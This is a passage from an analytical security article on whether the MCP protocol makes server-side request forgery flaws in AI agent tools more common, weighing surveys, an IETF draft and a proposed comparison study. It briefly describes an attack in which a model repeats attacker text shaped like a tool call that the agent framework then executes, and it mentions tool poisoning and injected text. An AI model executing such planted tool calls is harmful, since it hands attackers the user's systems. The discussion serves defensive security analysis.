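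This is a plausible cause, and Ananto and colleagues provide some support for it. They gave a model text in the format of a tool call and asked it to repeat the text. The surrounding software then ran the repeated text as a real call, with inputs the attacker had chosen. The attack worked in six agent frameworks, including LangGraph and CrewAI. A tool therefore cannot treat an input as safe just because it is in the right format. But the weakness was in how agent frameworks handle a model's output, so it would exist without MCP.

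The draft's case against the protocol itself is weaker. Syed writes that the MCP specification contains no binding security requirements, but the specification has required servers to validate all tool inputs since 2024. That rule doesn't list the addresses a tool should refuse, so a more specific one could help. He also cites MCPTox as evidence that the flaws he describes are exploitable in practice, but that benchmark tested tool poisoning, not SSRF. Syed had tried his own scanner only on test programs built to contain the flaws.

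The IETF has not endorsed the draft, which is an individual submission and was due to expire on 3 December 2026. Much of its practical advice is sound. For example, it recommends that operators restrict a server's outgoing connections in the operating system or container, which would still help if the server's own checks failed.

### What five cases can and cannot show

The five fixes rule out the simplest explanation, that every team had copied the same faulty library. A single patch could not have corrected the error in all five cases, as it could for the missing `Host` check in an SDK. The fixes do not show that MCP made the error more likely.

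SSRF was common long before MCP. The blog post *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* (2026) notes that it is on the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of web security risks, and was behind the breach at the bank Capital One. The post interprets BlueRock's figure as a sign that MCP developers had not learned from web security. If so, the cause would be inexperience or haste, and the rate should fall as developers gain experience.

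SSRF may also recur because of what MCP servers do. Bishop Fox notes that retrieving content is among their most common functions, and only software that fetches addresses can have this flaw. Other familiar errors recur too. Akamai found unsafe database queries, missing authentication and exposed data in the MCP database servers for Apache Doris, Apache Pinot and Alibaba's RDS. If unrelated teams make many kinds of familiar error, the recurrence of SSRF needs no special explanation.

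Mohiuddin was also looking for SSRF, so his five cases mean little without the number of servers he examined. He would expect to find five after checking about 14 servers at BlueRock's rate, about 71 at the rate in *Exposed by Design*, or about 195 at ToFu's. One person with a scanner could check even 195 servers, so his prediction would probably have come true whether or not MCP makes SSRF more common.

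JPMorgan's server is the most informative of the five. Its team had written two tools for the same protocol, and only one had the necessary check. Stanciuc reports that the team had adapted the server from an Amazon project that avoided the problem by never fetching an address supplied by the caller. The protocol allowed both safe designs. At most, it made the unsafe one easy to write and left only the developers to catch the error.

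### The comparison that would settle it

A fair test would compare MCP tools that fetch URLs with ordinary web interfaces that do the same. Researchers would match them by age, size, programming language and type of developer, then run the same SSRF test on both. They would have to count every tool or interface that accepts a URL, including the safe ones. Companies that offer both an MCP server and a conventional web interface for the same product would make good pairs, because the same organisation is responsible for both.

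A third group should be tools that developers wrote for an AI agent without MCP. If those had as many flaws as MCP servers and ordinary web interfaces had fewer, the likely cause would be trust in a model's output rather than the protocol. If MCP servers alone had a higher rate of flaws, Mohiuddin's argument would be much stronger.

If the true rates were 7 percent for MCP servers and 3.5 percent for web interfaces, the study would need about 640 of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Kraishan and Sun and colleagues examined far more servers than that, but they and the other 2026 surveys in the table studied only MCP servers, so their rates cannot show whether MCP is worse than what developers would have built without it.

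Injected text can let an attacker exploit an MCP server without connecting to it, so the danger could differ even if the rates were equal.
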